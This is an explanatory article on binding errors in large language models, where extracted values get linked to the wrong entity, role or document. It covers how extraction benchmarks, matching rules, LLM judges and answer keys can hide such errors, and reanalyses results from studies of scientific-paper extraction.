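# Binding errors in large language models: keeping entities, attributes and values correctly linked across long documents

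## What does it mean to link an entity to its attributes, and what counts as a wrong link?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. People use these programs to extract facts from long documents, such as the size and result of every clinical trial in a stack of papers. The program has to find each fact and keep it linked to whatever it is about. A binding error occurs when the output links two items that both appear in the document but do not belong together.

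In an invented report on two drug trials, the trial of drug A had 120 patients and an odds ratio of 1.4, and the trial of drug B had 210 patients and an odds ratio of 0.8. The odds ratio here is the odds of recovery with the drug divided by the odds without it, so A seems to help and B seems to do harm. If a summary swaps the two ratios, every number in it still comes from the report, but a doctor who trusts it will prescribe the wrong drug.

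### Entities, values and records

The trial of drug A is an *entity*, the thing the report describes. Its sample size is an *attribute*, and 120 is the *value* of that attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, write such a link as a triple, such as (table, manufactured in, Australia). In this notation, the link between the trial and its sample size is (trial of drug A, sample size, 120). Terms vary between research groups, and Dai and colleagues call the middle item the "relation" and the last item, here called the value, the "attribute".

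A *record* is a set of fields that belong together, such as (drug A, 120 patients, odds ratio 1.4). Its *arity* is the number of fields that must be right together, here three. The definition comes from *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026), in which models filled in records from full research papers. The easiest queries ask for one field per paper, such as the sample size. The hardest asks for five at once: the presumed cause, the outcome, the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size. A record counts as correct only if every field matches and the model credits it to the right paper. An earlier study, *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026), uses "atom" for a single field tied to its document and "tuple" for the whole record.

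The invented report has two sample sizes and two odds ratios. There are two ways to assign the sample sizes and two ways to assign the ratios, which makes four complete tables. All four contain the right numbers, but only one links them correctly. For *n* entities with *m* attributes each, all values distinct, there are (*n*!)^*m* possible tables, so five trials with three attributes already give 1,728,000. A model does not choose among them at random, but finding all the numbers does not show which table is correct.

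### Mistakes of other kinds

Many extraction mistakes are not binding errors. The output may omit drug B's sample size. It may hallucinate a value, such as giving drug B 150 patients when that figure appears nowhere in the report. It may make the right link but miscopy the number, writing 102 instead of 120. Or it may assign the wrong category, such as labeling "drug A" a disease.

Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects what they count. *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system that turns scientific publications into a network of linked facts, has separate classes for omissions, surplus values, values with the wrong type or unit, and near misses, meaning numbers within 5% of the right one. If a study had 120 patients, 122 would be a near miss, but misreading the number as 102 would presumably count as a surplus value plus an omission. Assigning the wrong type is a common error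 in some tasks. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), where the task was to mark names in a text and sort them by type, wrong types made up 38.2% of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

The classes are worth separating because they need different remedies. *ArticleMiner* checks extracted records against a schema, a formal description of what a valid record looks like. With openly downloadable models on one collection of tables, the surviving records had a precision of 79 to 88% but a recall of only 10 to 43%, because the check can discard invalid records but can't restore ones the model never proposed. A check on form alone also can't detect a swap, because 210 is a valid sample size whichever drug it is linked to.

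Suppose the report had not given drug B's sample size, and the output filled the gap with 120, a number that appears elsewhere in the report. This is a borderline case between an invented value and a binding error. *Kastor* (2025), a study of small models trained to extract facts, distinguishes plausible values that are absent from the text from values that are in the text but belong to a different property. By that criterion, the 120 is a binding error. Tan and colleagues try to prevent this by telling models to write "not reported" when a paper gives no sample size.

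The number of binding errors in a set of results depends on how broadly the term is defined. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) tested twelve versions of extraction tools on 200 papers, most of them built on models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B. The tools had to extract each material's band gap, an energy that governs how it conducts electricity. The researchers counted 265 hallucinations and only 14 cases of "wrong pairing", where two materials had exchanged values. They also counted 461 cases in which the extracted value was in the paper but was not a band gap, and 394 in which the material was in the paper but had no band gap there. A broad definition would include these cases, because they also join real items that do not belong together. The low count of swaps is also partly due to the sample, since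 only 37 of the 200 papers reported a band gap.

### How links go wrong

The simplest binding error is the *swap*, in which two entities are given each other's values. For example, drug A is listed with drug B's 210 patients, and drug B with drug A's 120. Each row looks normal on its own, so a reader has to check the source to catch the error. Asking a model to check may not help. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted errors in a table of facts from ten documents and asked a language model to review it. The errors included swapped columns, which attached values to the wrong attribute, and swapped rows, which attached values to the wrong document. The model flagged none of the 40 affected cells and cited page numbers in support of them. It also accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates, so the result is better evidence that this model was a poor checker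 than that swaps are especially hard to detect.

*Role reversal* links the right two items but reverses the relation between them. In the example, the drug is the presumed cause and recovery is the outcome, but a reversed record would have recovery leading people to take drug A. The odds ratio can't reveal the error, because in a simple two-by-two table it is 1.4 whichever variable is treated as the cause. Tan and D'Souza found this error in GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, models from late 2025, even where table headers named the predictor and the outcome. The models often seemed to assign roles by order of mention. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) puts reversed relations in a separate category from wrong relations and from wrong entities or values, and allows one output to fall into several categories.

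A value can also come from *another analysis in the same document*. Say the report adds that among patients over 65 the odds ratio for drug A was 1.1. An output that gives 1.1 as the main result correctly identifies it as an odds ratio for drug A but omits the age condition. Tan and D'Souza describe this as binding drift and saw it most in papers that reuse the same variables across several tables or models. Adding a field for the condition makes the error visible but increases the arity.

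Finally, a value can come from *another document*. If the prompt also holds an older report on drug A with 90 patients, those 90 may end up in the record for the newer trial. *ARBITRA* (2026) tests this in computer security, where a model must list the attack techniques that a threat report describes. Mixing in passages from an unrelated but genuine report cut precision by 16.1% for GPT-5.4 and 17.0% for GPT-5.5, relative to their scores on clean input. The paper's own system, which combines several model-based "experts", lost 9.0%. One of those experts, which must point to a passage for every technique it lists, lost 17.0% of its precision when run alone, while its recall rose slightly. This is probably because the added passages contain real evidence of attack techniques, but come from the wrong report. Asking a model to quote its source therefore gives little protection against this error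 unless somebody also checks which document the quotation came from.

### An older problem

Psychologists knew of this problem long before language models existed. Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, explains that the brain codes the parts and properties of the objects we see in a distributed way, so some mechanism must bind the information about each object and keep it separate from the rest. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to objects one at a time when only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguishes them. People shown blue As and red Bs for an instant quite often report a blue B. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* reports that such errors are more frequent than reports of a feature that was never there, such as a green A. Vision scientists still disagree about how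 far the visual problem is a real one, as *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* shows. Language poses a related problem, that of binding words to their places in a sentence. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it in 1988 to argue against neural networks. They said that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that a network of mere associations does not explain why the two abilities occur together. Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with a method that represents each role and each filler as a vector, multiplies each role by its filler, and adds up the products, so that the two trials become A⊗120 + B⊗210. Applying the vector for A then returns 120, exactly if the role vectors are at right angles and have length one, and with some of 210 mixed in if they overlap.

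### How a model can link words at all

Smolensky built the binding in by hand, but today's language models have to learn it. A model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Tan and colleagues give a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. The papers in their collection average 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, so about 65 to 85 of them would fit. Fitting a document into the window makes its words available, but the model still has to link each entity to its attributes.

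The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*; Qwen3-32B, for instance, has 64. The vector for a token at a given layer is its *activation*. At the bottom of the stack the activation for "120" carries little beyond the number itself. Higher up it also carries information about the surroundings, and *attention* brings that information in. (The word is the same as Treisman's, but the process is not.) For each token *i*, an attention step computes a score *s* for every token *j* up to and including *i*, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

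$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

It then adds to the activation of token *i* a mixture of information from those tokens, in proportion to their shares.

This is enough to make binding possible. In the sentence "The trial of drug A had 120 patients", attention at "120" can bring in "drug A" from a few words back, so the activation there carries both the number and the drug it belongs to. Tokens in a later question about drug A can then attend strongly to this marked token and copy the number from it. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) sketches the same route for "The square is red", along with less direct ones that use the order of the entities. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the token "A" can never take on the 120 that follows it, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out.

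The arithmetic does not guarantee that the correct token gets the largest share of attention. Suppose only two tokens matter, and "120" scores 3 while "210" scores 2. The shares are then 73% and 27%, and a small change in the scores would reverse them. A database stores drug A and 120 in the same row, but in a model the link between them is a matter of degree and depends on scores learned in training. A competing value such as "210" also has the same type and appears in nearly the same wording. Real models are far more robust than this toy case because they run many attention steps in parallel in every layer.

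Some wordings still make it hard for models to link entities to their attributes. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models what Bob prepares in this example: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The answer is drinks, but the wording pushes the model to store two links on the single token "food" and two more on "drinks". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B struggled with the question, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, answered it correctly.

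A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to store the link. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (*Legible Failures*, 2026) studied models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They could often read the correct link from the activations in the same trials where the model answered wrongly.

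## How are wrong links measured, and why can a high accuracy score hide them?

To score an extraction, researchers compare the model's output with an *answer key*, a list of the facts that a correct output should contain. *Precision* is the share of the output that is right, and *recall* is the share of the key that the output includes. If a model reports only the trial of drug A from the two-trial report, and reports it correctly, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

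$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 here is 67%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by reporting only one safe fact or by listing every possible one.

All three figures depend on what counts as one item. The summary with the swapped odds ratios lists 120 patients and a ratio of 0.8 for drug A, and 210 patients and a ratio of 1.4 for drug B. If each value only has to occur in the report, the summary scores 100%. If each value must also belong to the drug it is listed under, the score is 50%, because the sample sizes are right and the ratios are wrong. If both values for a drug must be right to count as one correct item, the score is 0%.

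Some common scores ignore links. *KIEval* (Khang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) criticises "entity F1", a standard score for data from receipts and forms, because it compares each labelled value with the answer key but ignores which row the value came from. The paper gives a made-up output for a three-line restaurant bill that includes all nine names, quantities and prices but shuffles them between the dishes. Its entity F1 was 1.0. The score fell to 1/3 when values also had to be in the right row, and to 0 when whole rows had to match. In a real example from the paper, Donut, an older model trained to read document images, attached the prices on a tilted receipt to the wrong dishes, and entity F1 for the prices was again 1.0.

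In a larger extraction, one swap barely changes the field score. For example, ten records with five fields each contain 50 values. If two records swap their values for one field, 48 values (96%) are still correct, but only eight records (80%) are completely correct. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds a stricter measure, the share of documents in which every record is correct. If all ten records came from one document, that score would be 0%.

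### Record scores fall even when nothing is mixed up

A model can get a low record score without making any wrong links. Suppose a record has six fields, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. In general, *k* independent fields with accuracy *p* give a record score of *p*ᵏ, which falls as the number of fields rises.

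The results in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) fit this formula closely. In one test, models had to sort items from short financial texts into seven lists, such as companies, dates and sums of money, but did not have to link a company to its date or its money. The third column below is the field score raised to the seventh power.

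| Model | Fields right | Expected if errors are independent | Documents with all seven fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.2% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 43.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 thus lost 25 points between the field score and the document score on a task with no records to mix up.

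The fit is not always this good. Goh and Mueller also had models look for 56 kinds of personal information in a text and leave a field empty if the text did not contain it. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, or slightly more than one error per document on average. If the errors were independent, about 30% of documents would have been error-free, but 46% were, so the errors must have clustered in some documents. One reason may be that a value in the wrong field often causes two errors, one in the field that should be empty and one in the field that should contain the value. Fields also differ in difficulty, so a baseline is more accurate if it multiplies the accuracies of the individual fields instead of using their average. For example, five fields at 100% and one at 70% average 95%. Multiplying the six accuracies gives an expected record score of 70%, while using the average for every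 field gives 74%.

A record score well below the independence baseline can be evidence of binding errors if the field scores used to compute the baseline don't already include those errors. In the example with ten records, 96% of fields are in the right place, so the baseline is 0.96⁵, or 82%. The actual record score is 80%, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the swap. If a field instead counts as right whenever its value appears anywhere in the key, the field score and the baseline are both 100%, and the 20-point gap is due to the swap. With real outputs, researchers can approximate this by asking the model for each field on its own and then for the whole record. The comparison is still indirect, because a model may also leave more out when records are longer.

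*STAR-OPD* (2026), a study of product reviews, avoids one source of doubt by scoring the same outputs on progressively more fields together: the thing reviewed, then that thing and the aspect discussed, then both with the reviewer's feeling about that aspect, and finally the full four-part record. This shows at which field the score drops, though the independence baseline still applies.

The most direct evidence is a count of outputs whose parts are all correct but wrongly combined. Tan and D'Souza, who saw scores fall as models had to bind more fields, did something similar when they separated role reversals and misattributed numbers from failures to recognise an entity. Khang and colleagues estimate these errors automatically by comparing two scores for the same output, one that ignores rows and one that takes them into account. On a set of real receipts, GPT-4o scored 73.6 without rows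 and 72.9 with them, and Qwen2-VL scored 77.1 both times. Both models date from 2024 and missed or misread many values, but they rarely put a correct one in the wrong row. These results are weak evidence about long documents, which contain far more competing values.

### Pairing the output with the key

A model may list its records in any order, so the scoring program has to match output records to true ones before comparing them. Most recent studies pair records one-to-one, so that three copies of one correct record can't earn credit three times. They often use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the greatest total similarity.

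Pairing rows by similarity can make a binding error seem less serious than it is. Suppose an output swaps both values, so that drug A has 210 patients and a ratio of 0.8, and drug B has 120 patients and a ratio of 1.4. The output's row for drug A then matches the true row for drug B in two fields, and the true row for drug A in only one. The algorithm therefore pairs each row with the wrong drug's true row and counts four of the six fields as right, for a score of 67%, with only the drug names marked wrong. Pairing by name would count only the two names as right, for a score of 33%. A program that paired the rows by similarity but scored only the numbers would give 100%.

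Some studies pair records by a *key*, a few fields that must agree before the program compares the rest. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) uses a stricter key that includes the type of experiment and the cell line, and a looser one that treats them as ordinary fields. A wrong cell line prevents a match under the stricter key, but under the looser key the records can still match, and the cell line counts as one wrong field.

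Scores also depend on how unpaired records are counted. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (2026) includes unpaired true rows in its main score, so omissions lower it, but ignores surplus output rows. Under that rule, a model that listed each drug twice, once with each odds ratio, would score 100% because both true records are among the four, even though its precision would be 50%. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) counts surplus rows but sets no minimum similarity for a pair. An output row that shares almost nothing with any true row can therefore still be paired with one, and then counts as a record with wrong fields instead of one invented record and one omitted record.

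*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compares list items by position. This makes sense for a transcript, where order is part of the answer, but omitting one item at the top of a list would shift every later item out of place.

Other metrics include links in the score. *PulseBench-Tab* (2026) treats a table as a set of links between neighbouring cells and checks how many the output preserves. A table of the two trials with three columns and no header has seven such links, and swapping the odds ratios breaks three of them, although the metric gives partial credit for similar text. *LitXBench* (2026), by contrast, gives half its weight to measurements and pairs them without considering how the material samples they describe depend on one another. Its creators chose this because they consider correct measurements more important than those relationships.

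### Exact and lenient matching

The program must also determine when two pieces of text mean the same thing. "USA" should match "United States", and "BMI" should match "body mass index", but an exact comparison rejects both pairs.

Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, measured how much the choice of matching rule affects scores. They took one set of facts that GPT-4o had extracted from 149 computer security reports and scored it under seven matching rules. F1 was 0.16 when the text had to be identical and 0.70 when a similar meaning was enough. They also scored ten extraction systems on 50 of the reports under eight rules. For 11 of the 45 pairs of systems, which one ranked higher depended on the rule. Only five of the twelve published systems and benchmarks they examined had a matching rule that was described well enough for someone else to rebuild it.

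Two of the scoring choices Hakim and Song describe can hide binding errors. Some rules count a fact as correct even when its subject and object are reversed. Some programs pool all documents before matching, so a fact credited to the wrong report still counts as correct if it is true of another one. Hakim and Song found this fault in their own program and corrected it. In their data, pooling had raised the number of facts counted as correct by 6.4%.

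Lenient matching of numbers and dates can also accept a competing value. *Problem Solved?* (2025) reviewed answers that failed an exact comparison but passed a looser one, including a filing date of 31 October 2016 where the right answer was 8 October. The two dates share most of their characters, so a spelling comparison rates them as close. Many evaluations therefore allow some variation in names but much less in numbers.

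The matching rule can also affect how much linking appears to lower scores. Tan and colleagues use a strict level that accepts only exact matches in meaning, a medium level that also accepts answers with extra detail, and a lenient level that accepts answers with missing detail as well. For queries that link a study's population to its sample size, its location or both, average F1 was 20.7% under strict matching, 42.7% under medium and 71.3% under lenient. For the same kinds of field on their own, it was 53.4% under strict matching and 78.2% under lenient. The gap between single and linked fields was 33 points under strict matching but only 7 under lenient matching, which suggests that much of the strict gap came from the level of detail. For queries about variables and statistical methods, the score for linked fields rose only from 35.8% under strict matching to 47.2% under lenient, so the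 level of detail explains much less of the loss.

### Averages, judges and answer keys

An average can weight every record equally or every paper equally. If a model gets both records right in one paper and 49 of 98 right in another, the average over records is 51% and the average over papers is 75%. Tan and colleagues average over papers so that a few papers with many results don't dominate the score. This is reasonable, but it gives less weight to each record in those papers, where there are the most chances to mix results up.

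Since exact comparison is too crude and human grading is slow, many studies use another language model as a *judge*. Tan and colleagues tested theirs on 100 pairs of outputs and true records. Two independent human graders agreed on 93% of the pairs, and where they agreed, the judge's verdict matched theirs in 85% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. There were four possible verdicts, so some disagreements may be about the amount of detail and would not change a lenient score. In Hakim and Song's data, human reviewers agreed with a model judge 86% of the time, while no mechanical rule reached more than 71%.

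Other judges have done much worse. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. Accuracy was usually below 50%, and rose by about 15% on average when the outputs had a fixed structure. The test was harder than the one by Tan and colleagues because the judge had to count both the total relations and the correct ones in an output, and both counts had to match a person's.

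An overall agreement figure can also hide cases where an LLM judge agrees poorly with people. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges rated whether two database entries describe the same thing, and the prompt included the correct label. Their ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.78 to 0.87 for entries that did not match but only 0.23 to 0.41 for true matches. This may be partly because people gave nearly all true matches a similar, very high rating, which leaves little variation to correlate. Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. However, opinions differ more about how to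 rate a summary than about a sample size.

Even a perfect judge can only compare an output with the answer key, and keys contain errors. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the answer keys of every public structured-extraction dataset they studied. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the first author wrote the whole key alone and then checked each paper a second time. Tan and colleagues note that their test of the judge does not validate the key, and that comparisons between models are safer than the absolute scores. A single reader can also miss things. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), one reviewer had extracted the reference data. Two ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 13 and 10 passages that fitted the review but were missing from that reviewer's set, so a program scoring against that set would count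 them as errors.

A key may also lack a field that matters. Without a field for age group, drug A has two correct odds ratios, 1.4 and 1.1, and nothing to tell them apart. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) found this problem in a database of materials extracted from papers. Depending on which fields were compared, 39 to 72% of the accepted records matched another record in every field except the measured value. Even a correctly copied number could be useless, because the record lacked the conditions of the measurement.

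### Real and synthetic documents

Real documents have the layouts, wording and gaps that models have to process in practice, but the source of a wrong answer is hard to trace. If a model wrongly reports that drug A's trial had 210 patients, the number may come from drug B's trial, a subgroup or a misread table, and someone has to check the document to find out which.

With synthetic documents, researchers can choose the facts first and then generate the text. If every value is different, they can tell whether a wrong answer is another entity's value. For example, a wrong answer of 210 can only be drug B's value, while 150 matches no drug in the document. They can also vary the number of competitors while holding everything else constant.

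Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, combine both kinds in a collection of 370 business documents. For most real documents, several extraction systems propose values. If all of them agree, the value goes into the key, and otherwise a reviewer decides. This saves labour, but a wrong link that every system makes would enter the key as the truth. People check every field of the scanned forms. For very long lists, a program creates documents that imitate real filings from known data, so the key is exact. (The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, which came first in their ranking.)

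*ExtractBench* describes putting values in the wrong record as a typical failure in long lists, but its main score does not separate these errors from other wrong values. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those over 50 pages, and the researchers attribute such falls mainly to missing records. Without separate figures for precision and recall, a reader could easily think the model had confused records instead.

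An exact answer key helps only if the scoring program uses it. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* tests models on synthetic letters to investors and sorts errors into types such as missing values, wrong signs, rounding and figures that are off by a power of ten. It has no type for a correct figure attached to the wrong company, though its key has the information needed to detect this error. Synthetic tests also vary in how many competing answers they include. A basic needle test, in which a model must find one planted sentence in a long text, may have none.

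## How often do models link findings wrongly when they read scientific papers?

No single rate exists, because tests use different tasks and counting methods. Results range from an audit of 120 polymer records, which found no value linked to the wrong sample, to one run of a crystal database, in which nearly half of the wrong values were correct numbers stored in the wrong place. The most detailed evidence comes from two related studies of 52 research papers. Tan and D'Souza published the first in February 2026 and counted specific kinds of wrong link. Tan and colleagues repeated the work in November with newer models and different scoring, but did not repeat that count.

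### The papers and the queries

Most of the 52 papers came from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. The papers cover five fields, with nine to eleven in each. The engineering papers relate hotel features to energy use, and the medical papers relate body measurements to eye conditions. Papers in the other three fields cover environmental stress in plants, carbon storage and biodiversity, and compassion and burnout.

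Papers like these report many *effect sizes*, which measure how strongly two variables are related, such as odds ratios or correlations. The answer key for the November study lists 1,178 of them, or about 23 per paper. In the February study's key, the median medical paper had 35 and the one with the most had 78. A model reading a paper with 35 odds ratios has to link each one to the right pair of variables, when any of the other 34 would also look plausible for that pair.

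The queries start with one field and add more. Some cover study descriptors (the country, the sample size and the population), first separately and then together. Others cover findings, starting with the statistical method and the variables, and then each *predictor* (a variable that a study uses to explain another) together with its outcome. The longest query is for a six-part record of document, predictor, outcome, method, condition and effect size. In the invented drug report, one record would be (report, drug A, recovery, logistic regression, patients over 65, 1.1).

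In February the models were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. In November they were GPT-5.4 and four models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-122B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. None of the models had search tools or could run code. Each model answered every query both with all of a field's papers in one prompt and with one paper at a time. The scores below are averages of the two settings unless noted otherwise.

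| What the query asks for | Average F1, February | Average F1, November |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 83% |
| Sample size | 70% | 75% |
| Population | 35% | 41% |
| Variables, in any role | 44% | 71% |
| Predictors | 37% | 57% |
| Outcomes | 42% | 66% |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 26% | 42% |
| Pairs with method | 21% | 39% |
| Pairs with method, condition and effect size | 0% | 30% |

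The November column is calculated from the scores for individual queries in the paper's appendix (Table C2). It uses medium matching, which accepts answers with extra detail.

### Wrong links in the February outputs

Tan and D'Souza examined the *spurious* outputs, meaning those that matched no record in the answer key. The three queries about pairs of variables produced 4,430 of them. In 688 of these (15.5%), the model identified the right two variables but swapped predictor and outcome.

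They also looked at the two longer queries, which add the method and then the condition and effect size, with one paper at a time. These queries produced 2,403 spurious outputs. In 518 of them (21.6%), the pair of variables was in the key, but the model had attached it to the wrong method, effect size or condition.

Both percentages are shares of the wrong outputs only. Tan and D'Souza do not give the number of correct outputs, so the overall rate is unknown. Swaps would make up about 8% of all outputs if half were wrong, and about 14% if nine in ten were. The low F1 scores for these queries suggest that a large share was wrong. One misreading can also count more than once, because the models answered the three queries separately and could make the same swap in each.

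Some of the swaps may be matters of interpretation. A correlation between compassion and burnout is the same number whichever variable comes first, so the choice of predictor depends on the paper's research question and the annotator's reading of it. But swaps also occurred where table headings made the roles clear, and those are harder to explain as differences of interpretation.

The count of wrong attachments may also include misreadings. Attaching a pair to an effect size from another analysis is a binding error, while misreading the right effect size is not, and Tan and D'Souza do not explain how they told the two apart. But the errors were most frequent in papers that reuse variables across analyses, where one would expect models to mix up values from different analyses.

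They conclude that the failures stem from broken structure rather than a failure to recognise entities. Their counts show that broken links occur regularly, but don't show that recognition is sound. About 85% of the spurious outputs in the count of swaps were not exact swaps, and about 78% of those in the other count did not contain a real pair with a wrong attachment. The models also had trouble when they only had to link items to the document, scoring 44% on a plain list of variables and 35% on the population.

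### Papers with many results

For the six-part record, recall was lower in papers with more results. When models read one paper at a time, recall averaged 0.45 in papers with one to five records and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. In several of the papers with the most records, the models got no record right. Tan and D'Souza call this compression, meaning that the output covers only some of the dozens of associations a paper reports.

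These omissions could have the same cause as wrong links if a model loses track of which results it has already listed. Queries about study descriptors showed no comparable decline, but this is weak evidence that the problem is specific to findings, because a paper usually has only one country and one main sample size, however many associations it reports.

The recall figures also conflict with the F1 scores in the same paper. F1 for the six-part record was 0.00 for both models and both kinds of input, but F1 can't be zero if recall is 0.45. Rounding doesn't explain the conflict. At a recall of 0.32, F1 rounds to 0.00 only if fewer than about one output in 400 is correct. This query and a shorter one produced 2,403 spurious outputs combined, so that would allow at most about six correct records. The February key has 1,147 effect sizes, so a recall of 0.32 or more would normally mean hundreds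 of correct records. The recall figures may use a looser match, such as one that ignores the effect size, but the paper doesn't say so.

The reported input lengths also differ. Tan and D'Souza give about 20,000 tokens for all the papers in a field, while Tan and colleagues, who used the same collection and the same program to convert the papers to text, give 107,000 to 176,000. If the lower figure were right, each paper would have only about 2,000 tokens, far too few for a full article, and most of the results would be missing from the prompt. According to the February paper, the researchers did not shorten the articles, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. Tan and D'Souza repeat both the zero and the 20,000 tokens in the August 2026 conference version.

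### The November scores

With the newer models, average F1 was 65.5% for single study descriptors and 42.7% for linked ones. For findings, it was 64.0% for single fields and 42.5% for linked ones. (Averages over the individual queries come out up to a point higher.)

The score for the six-part record, previously near zero, averaged 30%. Gemma 4 scored highest at 46.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 44.7%, both with one paper at a time. MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest at 5.3%, with all papers in one prompt.

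The scoring changed between the two studies, so the better results don't necessarily show progress by the models. In February a program compared the characters of each output with the key and passed the uncertain cases to a language model. In November a language model judged the matches, at three levels of strictness. Tan and colleagues also refined some of the queries, and the key changed slightly. No model was tested in both studies.

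The results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that these changes explain part of the rise. This small model scored 66% on variables and 37% on pairs. In February, GPT-5.2 and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 44% on variables and 26% on pairs. The small model is unlikely to be that much better at the task.

Lenient matching shrank the gap between single and linked study descriptors to 7 points, but the gap between single and linked findings stayed close to 20 points under all three matching rules. Single and linked findings each gained about 11 points between strict and lenient matching, so something other than the level of detail must explain the gap between them.

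### Does linking explain the drop?

Tan and colleagues interpret the lower scores for linked fields as a weakness in binding. The calculations below test this interpretation using the scores for individual queries in the appendix table.

For study descriptors, the 23-point drop largely reflects which fields the queries contain. Every linked query includes the population, which is by far the hardest descriptor. Queries for the population alone scored 41%, against 83% for the country and 75% for the sample size. Linked queries scored about the same as the population alone: 36% when it was paired with the sample size, 51% with the country, and 42% with both. The single-field average is higher because it also includes the two easier descriptors.

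Population plus country scored ten points higher than population alone, and the pattern held for nine of the ten combinations of model and input. This is odd, because a record can't be right more often than its hardest part if the model gives the same answers each time. The models must have worded their answers differently, perhaps describing the population in a way closer to the answer key when the query also asked for the country. These scores give no sign that linking a population to its country is difficult.

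The obvious baseline for findings assumes that a model finds predictors and outcomes independently. The expected score for pairs is then roughly the product of the score for predictors and the score for outcomes.

| Model (November) | Predictors | Outcomes | Expected for pairs | Actual for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 69% | 43% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 73% | 42% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55% | 65% | 36% | 48% |
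| MiniMax-M2.5 | 56% | 66% | 36% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 57% | 32% | 37% |
| Average | 57% | 66% | 38% | 42% |

On average, pairs scored slightly better than the baseline, with three models above it and two below. MiniMax-M2.5 scored ten points below, but this is only weak evidence of wrong links because the model's output was erratic. On linked study descriptors with all papers in one prompt, its score had a standard deviation of 31.8 points across three runs. GPT-5.4 was only about three points below the baseline, and Tan and colleagues ran it once because of the cost.

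The comparison is rough because F1 is not a probability and the single and paired scores count different things. Each predictor appears once in a list of predictors, but in a list of pairs it appears once for every outcome it is linked to. Suppose a paper tests three predictors, and body mass index appears in eight of its ten pairs. A model that recognises only body mass index finds a third of the predictors but may find 80% of the pairs. This could be why Gemma 4, with all papers in one prompt, scored higher for pairs (58.3%) than for predictors (55.4%), which would be impossible if the scores were probabilities.

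Averaging over papers causes another problem. Suppose a model scores 100% on both fields in an easy paper and 20% on both in a hard one. Its average for each field is 60%, and the product of those averages is 36%. But its expected scores for pairs in the two papers are 100% and 4%, which average 52%. Both effects probably make the 38% baseline too low, so a model that scores 42% could still be making many wrong links.

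The single scores also include some reversed roles, because a model that mistakes an outcome for a predictor loses points on the list of predictors as well as on the pairs. When the query asked for variables in any role, the average score was 71%. At that rate, the expected score for two variables would be 51%, nine points above the actual 42%. Reversed roles could account for some of that difference.

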